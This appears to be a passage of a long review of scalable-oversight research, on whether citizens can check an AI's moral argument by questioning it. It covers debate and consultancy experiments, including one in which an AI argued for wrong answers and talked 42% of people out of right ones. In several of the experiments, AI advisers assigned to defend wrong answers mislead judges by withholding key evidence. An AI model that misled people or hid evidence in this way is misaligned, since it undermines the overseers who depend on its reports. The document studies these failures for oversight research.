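Asking people to explain a topic themselves is another promising way to help them understand it. Meyers and colleagues cite earlier research in which explaining a topic often taught people more than other methods, such as reading about it twice. This is probably because explaining makes people look for the structure that connects different cases, which they must also do to answer the blindness question.

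The evidence from conversations with AI is weaker. Rani and colleagues had a language model classify the AI's tactics in each conversation and compared them with how well people spotted fakes. People whose AI asked them guiding questions did somewhat worse while it was helping them (a correlation of −0.18) but somewhat better alone afterwards (0.29). This would fit with the questions making people think for themselves. But the second correlation was only just significant, and the researchers examined 21 tactics, so it could easily be chance. Guiding questions also went with better accuracy before the AI gave any help in a session (0.46), so people who were already good at spotting fakes may have had conversations that invited more questions.

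Correcting misreadings therefore has much better experimental support than guiding questions do, at least in conversations with AI. The two methods could work together. After explaining step 4a, the AI could ask Marta how the argument would treat a flood in 2200 that destroys a million pounds' worth of property and injures a hundred people. If she discounted the injuries along with the property, her answer would show what the AI needed to correct. That misreading might never come to light if the AI waited for her next question.

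None of these experiments used a moral argument to test understanding. The closest was one of Alavi's five arguments for recycling, which appealed to social responsibility, but the fact that people had to remember from it was about keeping employees. The researchers who used credit charts also knew exactly what each chart could support, an advantage they would not have with moral arguments.

Medical consent forms would be a useful intermediate case. A patient has to decide whether to sign a document she didn't write. She can be right or wrong about the facts in it, such as how often the operation fails, but there may be no correct way to weigh them. A trial could give half the patients the form and the other half the form plus a chatbot, then ask everyone to say, without help, what would probably happen if they refused the operation. A similar trial could use voting guides. A voter could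 question a chatbot about a proposed tax before saying whether she supports it, and a researcher could then test whether she knows who would pay it.

For the argument about 2200, a trial could compare three groups that each spent twenty minutes on it. The first would read the summary and the published tree, the second would question the AI freely, and the third would question an AI that corrected misreadings and asked them to apply each reason. A week later, everyone would answer the blindness question and look for the planted flaw without an AI's help. If the first group did as well as the second, asking questions would have added little to the second group's understanding, even if they enjoyed it.

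## Experiments in which lay judges question an AI that knows more

Marta could pass every test of understanding and still be wrong to accept the argument, because the AI may have left out the best reason against it. To measure how often questioning exposes a bad argument, researchers need questions whose answers they already know and an adviser who sometimes defends the wrong answer.

Arbital's *Human arguments and AI control*, a post from the blog of Paul Christiano, who helped to propose AI debate, contrasts two ways of defining a good action. It could be one that a person would approve of after long, idealised reflection, or one that she would approve of after hearing a detailed explanation of its advantages, disadvantages and alternatives. Christiano finds the first definition useful as a concept, but the second much easier to act on. Drill-down relies on explanation, so it works only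 if people can tell good actions from bad ones when an AI has chosen its explanations for being compelling, whether or not they are honest.

The post suggests testing this with human experts in place of AIs. For example, physicists who don't care about the truth might advise an undergraduate on how a new experiment will turn out. She has little time and controls only what the physicists are rewarded for. She could ask one for a recommendation, ask another to argue against it, and reward whoever persuades her. If her answers are nearly as good as the physicists' own, explanation works across a knowledge gap of that size. Christiano warned that human experts might be too polite, or too bad at lying, to make this a fair test.

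### One adviser or two

Researchers have since run many versions of this test, often using reading comprehension questions about a text that the advisers have read and the judge hasn't. In one question from the usual dataset, the judge has to say why a magazine article's author tells a story about his vehicle. The right answer is that he wants to make a point about what affects the economy most. Suppose the wrong answer is that he wants to warn readers against buying the same car.

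In a consultancy, the judge questions a single adviser. Experimenters randomly assign the adviser an answer to defend, and the judge doesn't know whether it is the correct one. An adviser defending the wrong answer might quote a passage about a breakdown and omit the next paragraph, on fuel prices. The judge can ask what comes next, but the adviser decides what to show her. In a debate, a second adviser defends the other answer and can quote the missing paragraph. Software marks the quotations that match the text, so the judge can trust their wording, but they may still leave out relevant passages.

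### Science-fiction stories

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had 19 people at New York University, most of them student debaters, take turns as advisers and judges. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't see. Judges could continue for as many rounds as they liked, but each round slightly lowered their score. They chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, although consultancies averaged four rounds and debates fewer than three. Advisers defending the wrong answer in a consultancy fooled the judge 40% of the time.

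When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, judges were no more accurate with debate (78%) than with consultancy (80%). GPT-4 misled judges in only 13% of the consultancies where it defended the wrong answer.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got stronger arguments from the AI by having GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each one and another AI pick the most persuasive. After three rounds, 21 trained judges chose the right answer in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. People who saw only the questions and the possible answers were right 60% of the time.

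In some sessions judges could question the advisers, and in others they read a finished transcript. In debates, judges were equally accurate either way. In consultancies, their accuracy did not differ significantly, though the finished transcripts there already contained questions from another AI.

This is discouraging for drill-down, but the judges could speak only twice. When an AI did both the questioning and the judging, accuracy in consultancies rose as the number of rounds increased to six, because advisers defending wrong answers became less convincing. Longer questioning may therefore help people where two questions don't. The result also suggests that a citizen might gain about as much from reading someone else's good questions as from asking her own.

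Both teams read the sessions in which judges chose wrongly. The most common problem in consultancies was that the judge never got the key evidence out of an adviser defending the wrong answer. This contributed to 52% of the mistakes in Michael and colleagues' experiment and 74% in Khan and colleagues'. Judges often asked for evidence on the other side, got something harmless, and then couldn't tell whether the adviser was hiding anything. Marta would be in the same position if she asked the AI what it had left out of the argument about 2200.

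### Disputed claims and unfamiliar science

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19 because people are more likely to have prior opinions about the pandemic than about an obscure science-fiction story. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who could question GPT-4o over three rounds. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 70% in debates and fell from 61% to 60% in consultancies.

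That small change in consultancies hides two large ones. The published results can be regrouped by which answer the single adviser defended:

| Answer the adviser defended | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|
| The right one | 62% | 84% |
| The wrong one | 61% | 37% |

Judges who started with the right answer gave it up in half of the sessions in which an adviser argued against it. Those with mainstream views did so in 60%.

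Judges were also too confident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who is 90% sure and wrong scores 0.81, while always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges averaged 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, in which they questioned a single adviser, so they would have scored better in consultancies by always saying 50%.

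*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment with 507 people and a much stronger adviser, Claude Opus 4.5. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among people who read a debate, and went from 51% to 49% among people who questioned a single adviser.

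The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the debate group happened to start well below half right, and people who are guessing tend to score closer to half on a second try. With only about 90 people in the group, 58% isn't clearly better than guessing. The evidence for debate looks stronger when Carro and colleagues include people who read a debate before discussing it in a group, which brings the share of right answers to 61%. But even in this larger set, about a quarter of the most confident judgements were wrong.

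Another group read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. For example, after a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, they were asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58% of the time, which Carro and colleagues interpret as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to other claims. They may be right, but the interval runs from 49% to 67%, so the debate may not have helped.

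Many researchers now use a weaker AI as the judge, as in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). Carro's team got mixed results from such judges, and debate made some of them less accurate.

### Talking people out of right answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how a single AI affects people's answers. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In one experiment, the last discussion was about the correct answer each person was most confident in, at 95% on average. The AI always argued for the wrong answer, and it persuaded 42% of people to abandon the right one. When it stated the wrong answer without reasons or discussion, only 17% did so.

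The comparison can't show that conversation caused the harm, because the bare statement contained no argument. But being able to question the AI clearly didn't protect people from it.

The same experiment also gives some reason for hope, because conversation seems to have helped people tell true answers from false ones. In earlier discussions where the AI disagreed with them, participants who never learned the right answers adopted the AI's view 81% of the time when it was true and 48% of the time when it was false. Bare statements persuaded people less often and produced no such gap (25% when true and 32% when false).

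Across all four experiments, the advantage the AI gained from arguing for the truth depended on how confident people were in their first answer. Among people who were 90% confident, the AI was about 17 points more successful when it argued for the truth. Among those who were 50% confident, the difference was about one point. People who know a subject can use a conversation to test the AI, but those who don't will mostly follow it. Few people will know enough to judge every step of an argument about the year 2200.

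Discussion exposed a few claims as false. In one question, people had to say when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day was half as big as on day ten. The answer is day nine. GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for day five, conceded in 54% of conversations. Questioning should also work on a moral argument when a citizen can do the calculation herself. However, GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, though the researchers had dropped the sourdough question by then.

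People could learn to distrust a bad adviser, but only if somebody told them the right answer after each discussion. With that feedback, an AI that had been right four times in a row talked 67% of people out of a right answer they were confident in, compared with 21% for an AI that had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Nobody can give Marta that feedback on a moral question, so several bad answers might not make her more wary of the AI.

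### What a second AI adds

These are the shares of judges who ended up with the right answer:

| Experiment | Advisers | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 58% |

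Except in the experiment with GPT-4, adding a second adviser raised judges' accuracy by about ten points. The gain may grow as AIs get better at arguing. When Khan and colleagues used AI judges, the judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers did. *Confirmation bias* (2025) attributes the drop in accuracy to judges agreeing more often with a stronger adviser.

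But every single adviser in the table defended the wrong answer about half the time, which is a harsh assumption about an AI. The COVID-19 results give a rough idea of how much it matters. If the adviser is right with probability *q*, the judge is right with probability

0.84*q* + 0.37(1 − *q*)

Judges questioning the AI alone would match debate's 70% accuracy if the AI were right about 70% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, they would be right 79% of the time, and adding an opponent would lower their accuracy to 70%. They would be right 90% of the time if they always accepted the AI's answer. The calculation assumes that people respond to an argument in the same way whatever the AI's record, which is probably not quite true.

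A second AI therefore protects people against an adviser that is often wrong, but makes them less accurate if the adviser is nearly always right. For COVID-19 claims, someone can measure how often the AI is right and decide whether to add a second one. Nobody knows how often an AI is right about morality, which is a good reason to use a second AI for moral questions.

A citizen questions an AI to learn reasons as well as to get an accurate answer. Someone who simply defers to the AI learns none of them, while an opponent supplies those the first AI leaves out. In Marta's case, the opponent could tell her that the argument about 2200 doesn't limit how much today's poor may have to give up. The most common reason judges in consultancies went wrong was that they couldn't get this kind of information from the adviser. The opponent doesn't have to disagree with the conclusion. In most of these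 experiments, both debaters were copies of one model, instructed to defend different answers.

### Arguments without an answer key

Michael and colleagues caution that debate may work differently on ethical and political questions. One reason is that they could mark their judges' answers against official ones, though debaters who had read the stories rated the official answer as arguable or wrong about 13% of the time. If voters were debating whether to give equal weight to people born in 2200, a researcher could not mark their answers without first assuming which one was right.

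Moral arguments also lack quotations. In a survey of Khan and colleagues' judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes. When the researchers removed the quotes from the arguments, AI judges became less accurate in both debates and consultancies. Khan's team points out that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is correct.

In a moral argument, the closest equivalent to a quotation is a judgement that the listener already accepts. An AI can remind Marta that she wouldn't let a government discount a newborn, and she can confirm this without looking anything up. But its opponent can remind her, just as accurately, that she does let governments put their own people before foreigners. A quotation about fuel prices can settle why an author mentioned his car, but these two judgements don't settle Marta's original question of whether the unborn are more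 like children or like foreigners.

In a moral argument the AI has no hidden text, which seems to be an advantage. Marta can think about whether a date of birth matters without reading anything that only the AI has seen. The AI is ahead of her because it has thought of more cases and objections. But the lack of hidden text may make debate less useful. Carro and colleagues report that in earlier work where the advisers had no private information, debate didn't consistently beat letting judges answer on their own.

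### Planting an error

Researchers could get round the missing answer key by planting an error in an argument's logic. Besides testing comprehension, a planted flaw can show whether questioning an AI helps people to catch a bad argument. In the argument about 2200, step 3a says that governments owe full consideration to people who have no vote, such as young children. A researcher could change it to this:

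"Governments owe full consideration to some people who have no vote, such as young children. People born in 2200 have no vote. So governments owe them full consideration."

The reasoning now fails. Tourists have no vote either, and the first sentence doesn't establish whether people born in 2200 are among the "some". Ines and Daniel can agree that this inference is bad even though they disagree about what governments owe the unborn.

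Half the participants would get the altered argument and half the sound one. Some would only read it, some would question an AI that defended it, and some would question that AI with an opponent present. Everyone would then say whether the reasons, if true, established the conclusion, which step failed, if any, and how sure they were. If questioning a single AI helps, people who do it should catch the error more often than people who only read, without also rejecting the sound argument more often.

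People probably look harder for mistakes in arguments whose conclusions they dislike, so the researchers should also plant the same error in an argument against equal weight. If environmental campaigners caught the error only in that argument, the trial would have measured their politics.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) offers a use for the results. It treats a person questioning one AI as a consultancy, with the person as checker. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. A trial could estimate both rates for moral arguments by planting errors and having a logician and members of the public run the same checks.

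If a participant objected to the word "some", a capable AI might quietly go back to the original wording, which would remove the error. The participant should get credit for finding it. But the AI might also repair the step before anyone noticed a problem, so the researchers would have to read the transcripts to tell the two cases apart.

Moral arguments also probably go wrong more often because a premise is false or something important is missing than because the logic is faulty. Researchers could test for omissions by deleting step 4 and seeing who notices that the argument no longer deals with discounting. To plant a false moral premise, they would first have to decide which moral premises are false. They can also plant only errors that they know how to recognise, so they would learn little about obfuscated arguments, whose errors nobody can find, even if the score were perfect.

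## What people ask in practice, and whether the chance to ask makes a decision acceptable

In most of these experiments, people questioned an AI because researchers had recruited them to do it. If a government let the whole public question an AI about its reasoning, people would have to choose to ask. Web searches and courtrooms give a rough idea at best of how many would, because neither involves an AI defending a moral conclusion.

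### One click away from the source

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on the browsing records of 900 American adults who agreed to install a tracking app. In March 2025, about 18% of their Google searches produced an AI-written summary at the top of the page. The typical summary was 67 words long, and 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources. A reader who doubted a summary could check it with a single click, but people clicked on a cited source in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

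They were also less likely to click on an ordinary search result when the page had a summary (8% of visits, compared with 15%) and more likely to stop browsing (26%, compared with 16%). This doesn't prove that summaries make people less curious, because Google produces them more often for searches phrased as questions, and someone who wants to know how long to boil an egg may need only the answer. Typing a follow-up question into Google also wouldn't count as a click, although the person might have been pursuing a doubt.

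Even so, 1% is very low. A voter has more reason to check a claim about public budgets than one about eggs. But if the budget claim appears as a short paragraph at the top of a screen, she may treat it much like the one about eggs.

### What jurors ask

Jurors are a closer comparison, because they have to reach a verdict after listening to people who know more than they do. Arizona lets jurors in civil trials submit written questions for witnesses. For *Juror Questions During Trial*, Diamond, Rose and colleagues (2006) filmed 50 trials in Tucson, including the jury's deliberations, and analysed all 829 questions the jurors submitted. Most cases concerned car accidents and other injuries.

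Jurors asked questions in 48 of the 50 trials, but not many. The median jury asked ten questions, and more than half of the witnesses who appeared in person got none. Even among expert witnesses, jurors questioned slightly fewer than half.

The jurors' questions were mostly sensible. About 42% were what Diamond and colleagues call cross-checking, in which a juror compares a witness's account with something else, such as another person's injuries or an official standard. Another 28% asked for background facts or definitions. Only 8% seemed intended to prove a point, and only 6% of the questions to experts were about credentials. One juror asked an engineer how he could be sure that a man had hit his shoulder in a crash without knowing the man's weight or how he was sitting. This is a clear example of drill-down, since the juror was asking what supported one step of the engineer's argument.

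A single good question can matter a great deal. In one trial, the jury had to decide whether a medical procedure had partly paralysed a patient. A juror asked how long paralysis takes to appear after nerve damage, and the defence's expert said it appears immediately. The jurors returned to this answer three times while deliberating, concluded that the procedure hadn't caused the paralysis, and found for the doctor. They might have reached the same verdict without the answer, but they clearly used it in their reasoning.

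Cross-checking would be harder for Marta than for a juror, who can compare the plaintiff's doctor with the defendant's. She has only one AI to question, and it answers every question in the same confident tone. A second AI, or an independent list of objections, would let her cross-check its answers, which is what jurors seem to do most naturally.

Jurors also tended to ask for facts even when they had to judge whether someone had behaved reasonably. In a case about a furnace that caught fire, a juror asked how long the repairman had spent on the job. Citizens may do the same with the argument about 2200, asking many questions about waste stores and discount rates but none about the claim that a date of birth makes no moral difference (1b). If the government published the argument tree, it could check this by recording which steps people asked about.

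### The jurors who asked nothing

The federal courts of Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin tried the same practice between 2005 and 2008. The Seventh Circuit Bar Association's *Seventh Circuit American Jury Project Final Report* (2008) includes 286 jurors' accounts of how many questions they submitted.

| Questions submitted during the trial | Share of jurors |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| One or two | 23% |
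| Three to five | 12% |
| Six or more | 9% |
| Some, but the juror gave no number | 12% |

In trials where jurors submitted questions, they averaged 18 per trial, or about two per juror. If one step in the 340-step tree were flawed, a hundred citizens asking questions at that rate would have only about a 45% chance of reading it.

These figures don't show whether jurors who asked nothing had understood everything or were too lost or shy to ask. But 83% of jurors said being able to submit questions had helped them understand the facts, while only 56% had submitted any. Many of those who asked nothing must have felt they benefited from other people's questions. They may be right, although people's sense of having understood something is a poor guide to whether they have.

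How the judge invited questions strongly affected whether jurors asked any. Diamond and colleagues describe the first 27 trials in this project that allowed questions. In 20 of them, the judge invited questions during the testimony, and jurors submitted some every time. In the other seven, the judge mentioned the option only once, before the first witness, and jurors submitted none. Afterwards, only 38% of the jurors in those seven trials knew they had been allowed to ask questions. One judge invited questions after the first witness but not after later ones, and got questions only for the first witness.

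The judges chose their own procedures, so this was not an experiment, but the reminders probably made a difference. An AI could pause after each step to ask whether the citizen has any questions, as the more successful judges did. But a reminder won't be enough by itself. Habermolt's users got one every week, and hardly any of them corrected their agents. Jurors also had a duty to decide the case and nothing else to do in the courtroom.

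### An explanation that nobody asks for

Suppose a government publishes the argument about 2200 and lets everyone question the AI about it. Only two voters in a hundred ask anything, and parliament then adopts equal weight. The other 98 could have asked, and most of them couldn't explain the decision. Do they have grounds for complaint?

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, gives a demanding account of what a government owes its citizens. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same in return. He thinks that even well-used power threatens people's liberty, their standing as equals and their control over their shared life. So besides making good decisions, those in power must follow proper procedures and have the right to decide, and citizens must be able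 to find out whether they do.

To support this last condition, Lazar imagines a town that decides to appoint a hundred special constables to deal with litter. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. One of them then orders you to pick up some rubbish. She was selected, but neither of you can prove it. Lazar thinks the town tried to give her authority and failed, because authority depends partly on people being able to recognise it.

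It follows that people who govern must be able to explain their decisions. They owe this to the whole political community, including people whom a decision doesn't harm. But Lazar says the explanation only has to satisfy a reasonably competent citizen, so officials needn't tailor it to everyone's abilities. He also says they needn't explain every decision, as long as they can when asked.

An unused explanation can therefore be good enough, but only if people could have used it. In the seven trials without reminders, most jurors didn't know they had a right to ask questions. An explanation may also be too hard to follow. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, reports that 92% to 96% of sentences in a sample of European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying. That project was writing for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants, so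 most other citizens would presumably manage better. But when nobody uses an explanation, we don't learn whether a competent citizen could follow it. A government could find out by paying a few hundred randomly chosen people to question the AI, then testing what they had understood.

A deeper problem with treating drill-down as the explanation Lazar has in mind is that he distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it. The twelve steps of the argument about 2200 are a justification, because they give reasons why equal weight would be right. Lazar wants citizens to be able to learn how the decision came about, including which rules and evidence the decision-makers used and who authorised them. Marta could question all twelve steps without learning why ministers consulted an AI, who wrote its instructions, or whether it reached its conclusion for the reasons it gives. The faithfulness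 of an AI's explanations matters much more here than when she only wants to know whether an argument is good.

Part of Lazar's case also seems to require more than the chance to ask for an explanation. He imagines a person who bases every decision on her horoscope and, by luck, does very well. He thinks she is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they were right, and he says something similar is true of communities. If her astrologer had offered to explain each prediction and she had never accepted, it is hard to see how the offer alone would have made her more self-determining. Likewise, being allowed to look at an AI's reasons does little to help a public govern itself if the public never looks.

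Lazar treats self-determination as a matter of degree and says that a community should have *some* access to the reasons of those who act for it. That leaves open the possibility that some citizens understand those reasons on behalf of the rest.

### A panel that questions the AI for everyone else

Suppose the government picks a hundred citizens by lot and pays them to question the AI over six weekends. They could divide the argument tree among themselves, question a second AI that opposes the conclusion, and compare notes. They would then send every household a short report and publish their questions with the AI's answers, so that people who would never have asked anything could at least read the exchanges.

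For most people, though, the panel's report would be another fixed summary. Tom might accept it because a hundred people like him had looked into the matter, which is a better reason than the AI's own word, but he would still be deferring to the panel. The panel might also have given in to a very persuasive AI during those six weekends, so its report should include how many members disagreed and at which step.

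Lazar's example of the litter constables is a warning here too, because the town chose them by lot. Random selection doesn't give a panel authority if the public has never heard of it or can't find out how it reached its decision.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, provide some indirect evidence on whether people would accept a decision made this way. They surveyed 1,850 people in Germany. Each person read descriptions of six tasks involved in running a public deliberation, such as checking facts or summarising what people had said. The researchers randomly attributed three of the tasks to an AI and three to humans. After each description, people said how interested they would be in taking part and whether they agreed with statements such as "I trust this process".

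On average, people were less willing to take part when an AI performed the task, and they expected the deliberation to be worse. People reacted more favourably if they thought AI benefited society or tended to attribute human qualities to it, and less favourably if they saw it as risky.

People who dislike how a panel works may still accept its conclusion, just as many accept the results of elections they consider badly run. Sharoff points out that the survey didn't test any actual AI output, and experience may soften people's attitudes. People who chatted with ArgumentBot didn't seem to mind being told that their moderator was an AI. But the German survey mostly covered supporting tasks. An AI that starts with a moral conclusion and defends it for six weekends could easily provoke more resistance.

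The German results also point to a problem with recruiting the panel. If people who distrust AI are more likely to decline the invitation, the panel will contain too many people who like it. The conspiracy experiments suggest that AI persuades people more easily when they trust it. The panel would then be worse at finding flaws, and the sceptics who declined would have a good reason to doubt its report. Organisers already balance such panels by age and region, and they could also balance this one by attitude to AI.

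A more direct survey would describe a decision that the respondent opposes, since people will readily accept one they already wanted. It could vary whether an AI or human experts had answered the panel's questions, and whether the respondent could have asked questions too. The explanations might help, since Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, cites research on procedural justice in which people were more willing to accept decisions, even unfavourable ones, if the authorities gave them reasons they could understand.

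But Abiri uses "legitimacy" for the public's belief that power is rightful, while Lazar asks whether the power is in fact rightful. A courteous AI and a well-designed website might produce that belief even if the power isn't rightful. A government could infer from high acceptance in a survey that its decision was likely to last, but it would learn very little about whether it had met Lazar's standard.

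### Experts who don't deliver verdicts

The panel and the public would have less to defer to the AI about if it did not reach a conclusion. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, defends a similar role for human philosophers. He distinguishes strong moral experts, who know which moral position is correct and can work out what follows from it, from weak moral experts, who know several positions that might be correct and can work out what follows from each.

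Mintz-Woo doubts that philosophers can offer the public strong expertise. Philosophers disagree, nobody has a reliable way to tell which of them are right, and he wants an account that works even if people shouldn't take moral claims on trust. But philosophers are trained to notice implications that other people miss. They can point these out to help people see the drawbacks of each position and choose between them.

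For example, suppose Tom thinks that budgets should discount welfare itself at 3% a year. A weak expert would tell him that, if this is right for every government, a government in 1852 would have been right to count a year of illness in 2026 as 1/171 of a year of illness in its own time. Tom may accept that, or he may decide that he only meant to discount money. The expert would tell Ines, who favours giving future welfare equal weight, that she has to say how much today's poor may have to give up for people who aren't born yet.

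Both have to trust the AI about which conclusions follow from which premises, but not about what matters. Other people and other AIs can check those inferences much more easily than a moral verdict. A panel could also report in this form, which a voter could use in a minute or two. It could tell the public that someone who thinks of unborn compatriots as being like children should favour equal weight, and that someone who thinks of them as being like foreigners needn't.

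An AI could still steer people in this role. Every position has countless implications, and somebody has to select the important ones. Mintz-Woo says that implications are more interesting when they interact with people's intuitions in surprising ways, but many implications could meet that standard. If the AI told everyone about 1852 and nobody about today's poor, it would push people towards equal weight even if all its inferences were valid. The obvious remedy is to have advocates of each position choose the implications that their opponents must face. Mintz-Woo also writes about how individuals form moral beliefs, not how the public should choose policies, so using his idea for a panel goes beyond what he defends.

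### Contesting a decision without understanding it

Some people would object that the chance to question an AI protects citizens even if few of them ask or understand. Most people never appeal against a court's decision, but the right to appeal protects them anyway, partly because judges know that someone might. Similarly, one citizen who spots a bad step in an AI's reasoning can protect millions who never looked. Abiri's account of contestation fits this view. He wants people to have what he calls a credible second look, meaning that they can easily challenge a decision, have someone impartial review it, and get it put right if the challenge succeeds. Where explaining every decision isn't feasible, he thinks that published principles and a predictable way to challenge outcomes can partly replace explanations.

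If this is what questioning is for, a conversation with an AI is only a first step. To contest the decision, Marta would also need a reviewer other than the AI to rule on her objection about foreigners, and a government required to reconsider whatever depended on step 3.

Being able to contest a decision also protects some people better than others. A pensioners' organisation would have the resources to examine every step that might cost its members money. People born in 2200 would have the most to lose if the government wrongly rejected the argument, but they can't object.

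The opposing view is that a public which approves a conclusion without understanding it has only deferred, however many chances it had to ask. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, distinguishes two kinds of deference. In blunt deference, a speaker gives a reason without expecting the listener to see why it supports the conclusion. In subtle deference, the speaker does expect this but leaves the listener no room to argue back. Galley thinks the subtle kind is wrong because the speaker fails to return respect, and that it doesn't take away the listener's rational autonomy.

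A fixed summary can easily invite subtle deference, because it offers reasons but readers can't reply. Drill-down lets people argue, and on Galley's account this plausibly shows them respect even if they stay silent. But if 60% of voters approve equal weight after reading three sentences, most of them have still taken somebody's word for it, even though the government treated them decently by giving them the chance to argue. It would be wrong to announce that the public had examined the argument and found it sound.

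Voters often defer, and few could explain how their pension is calculated. Lazar considers a similar point about medicine, where most people would choose a drug that works over one that doctors can explain. He replies that trials can show whether the drug works, and that patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, whose interests match their own. No trial can show whether people born in 2200 deserve equal weight, and there is little else to catch a mistake, so deferring on this question is safe only if somebody is seriously contesting the argument.

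If nobody has objected to step 3b, the step may be sound, or nobody may have read it. A government could publish, beside each step, how many people had questioned it and how many had objected. If 40,000 people had asked about discounting and only eleven had opened step 3b, nobody could reasonably take the lack of objections to 3b as public acceptance.
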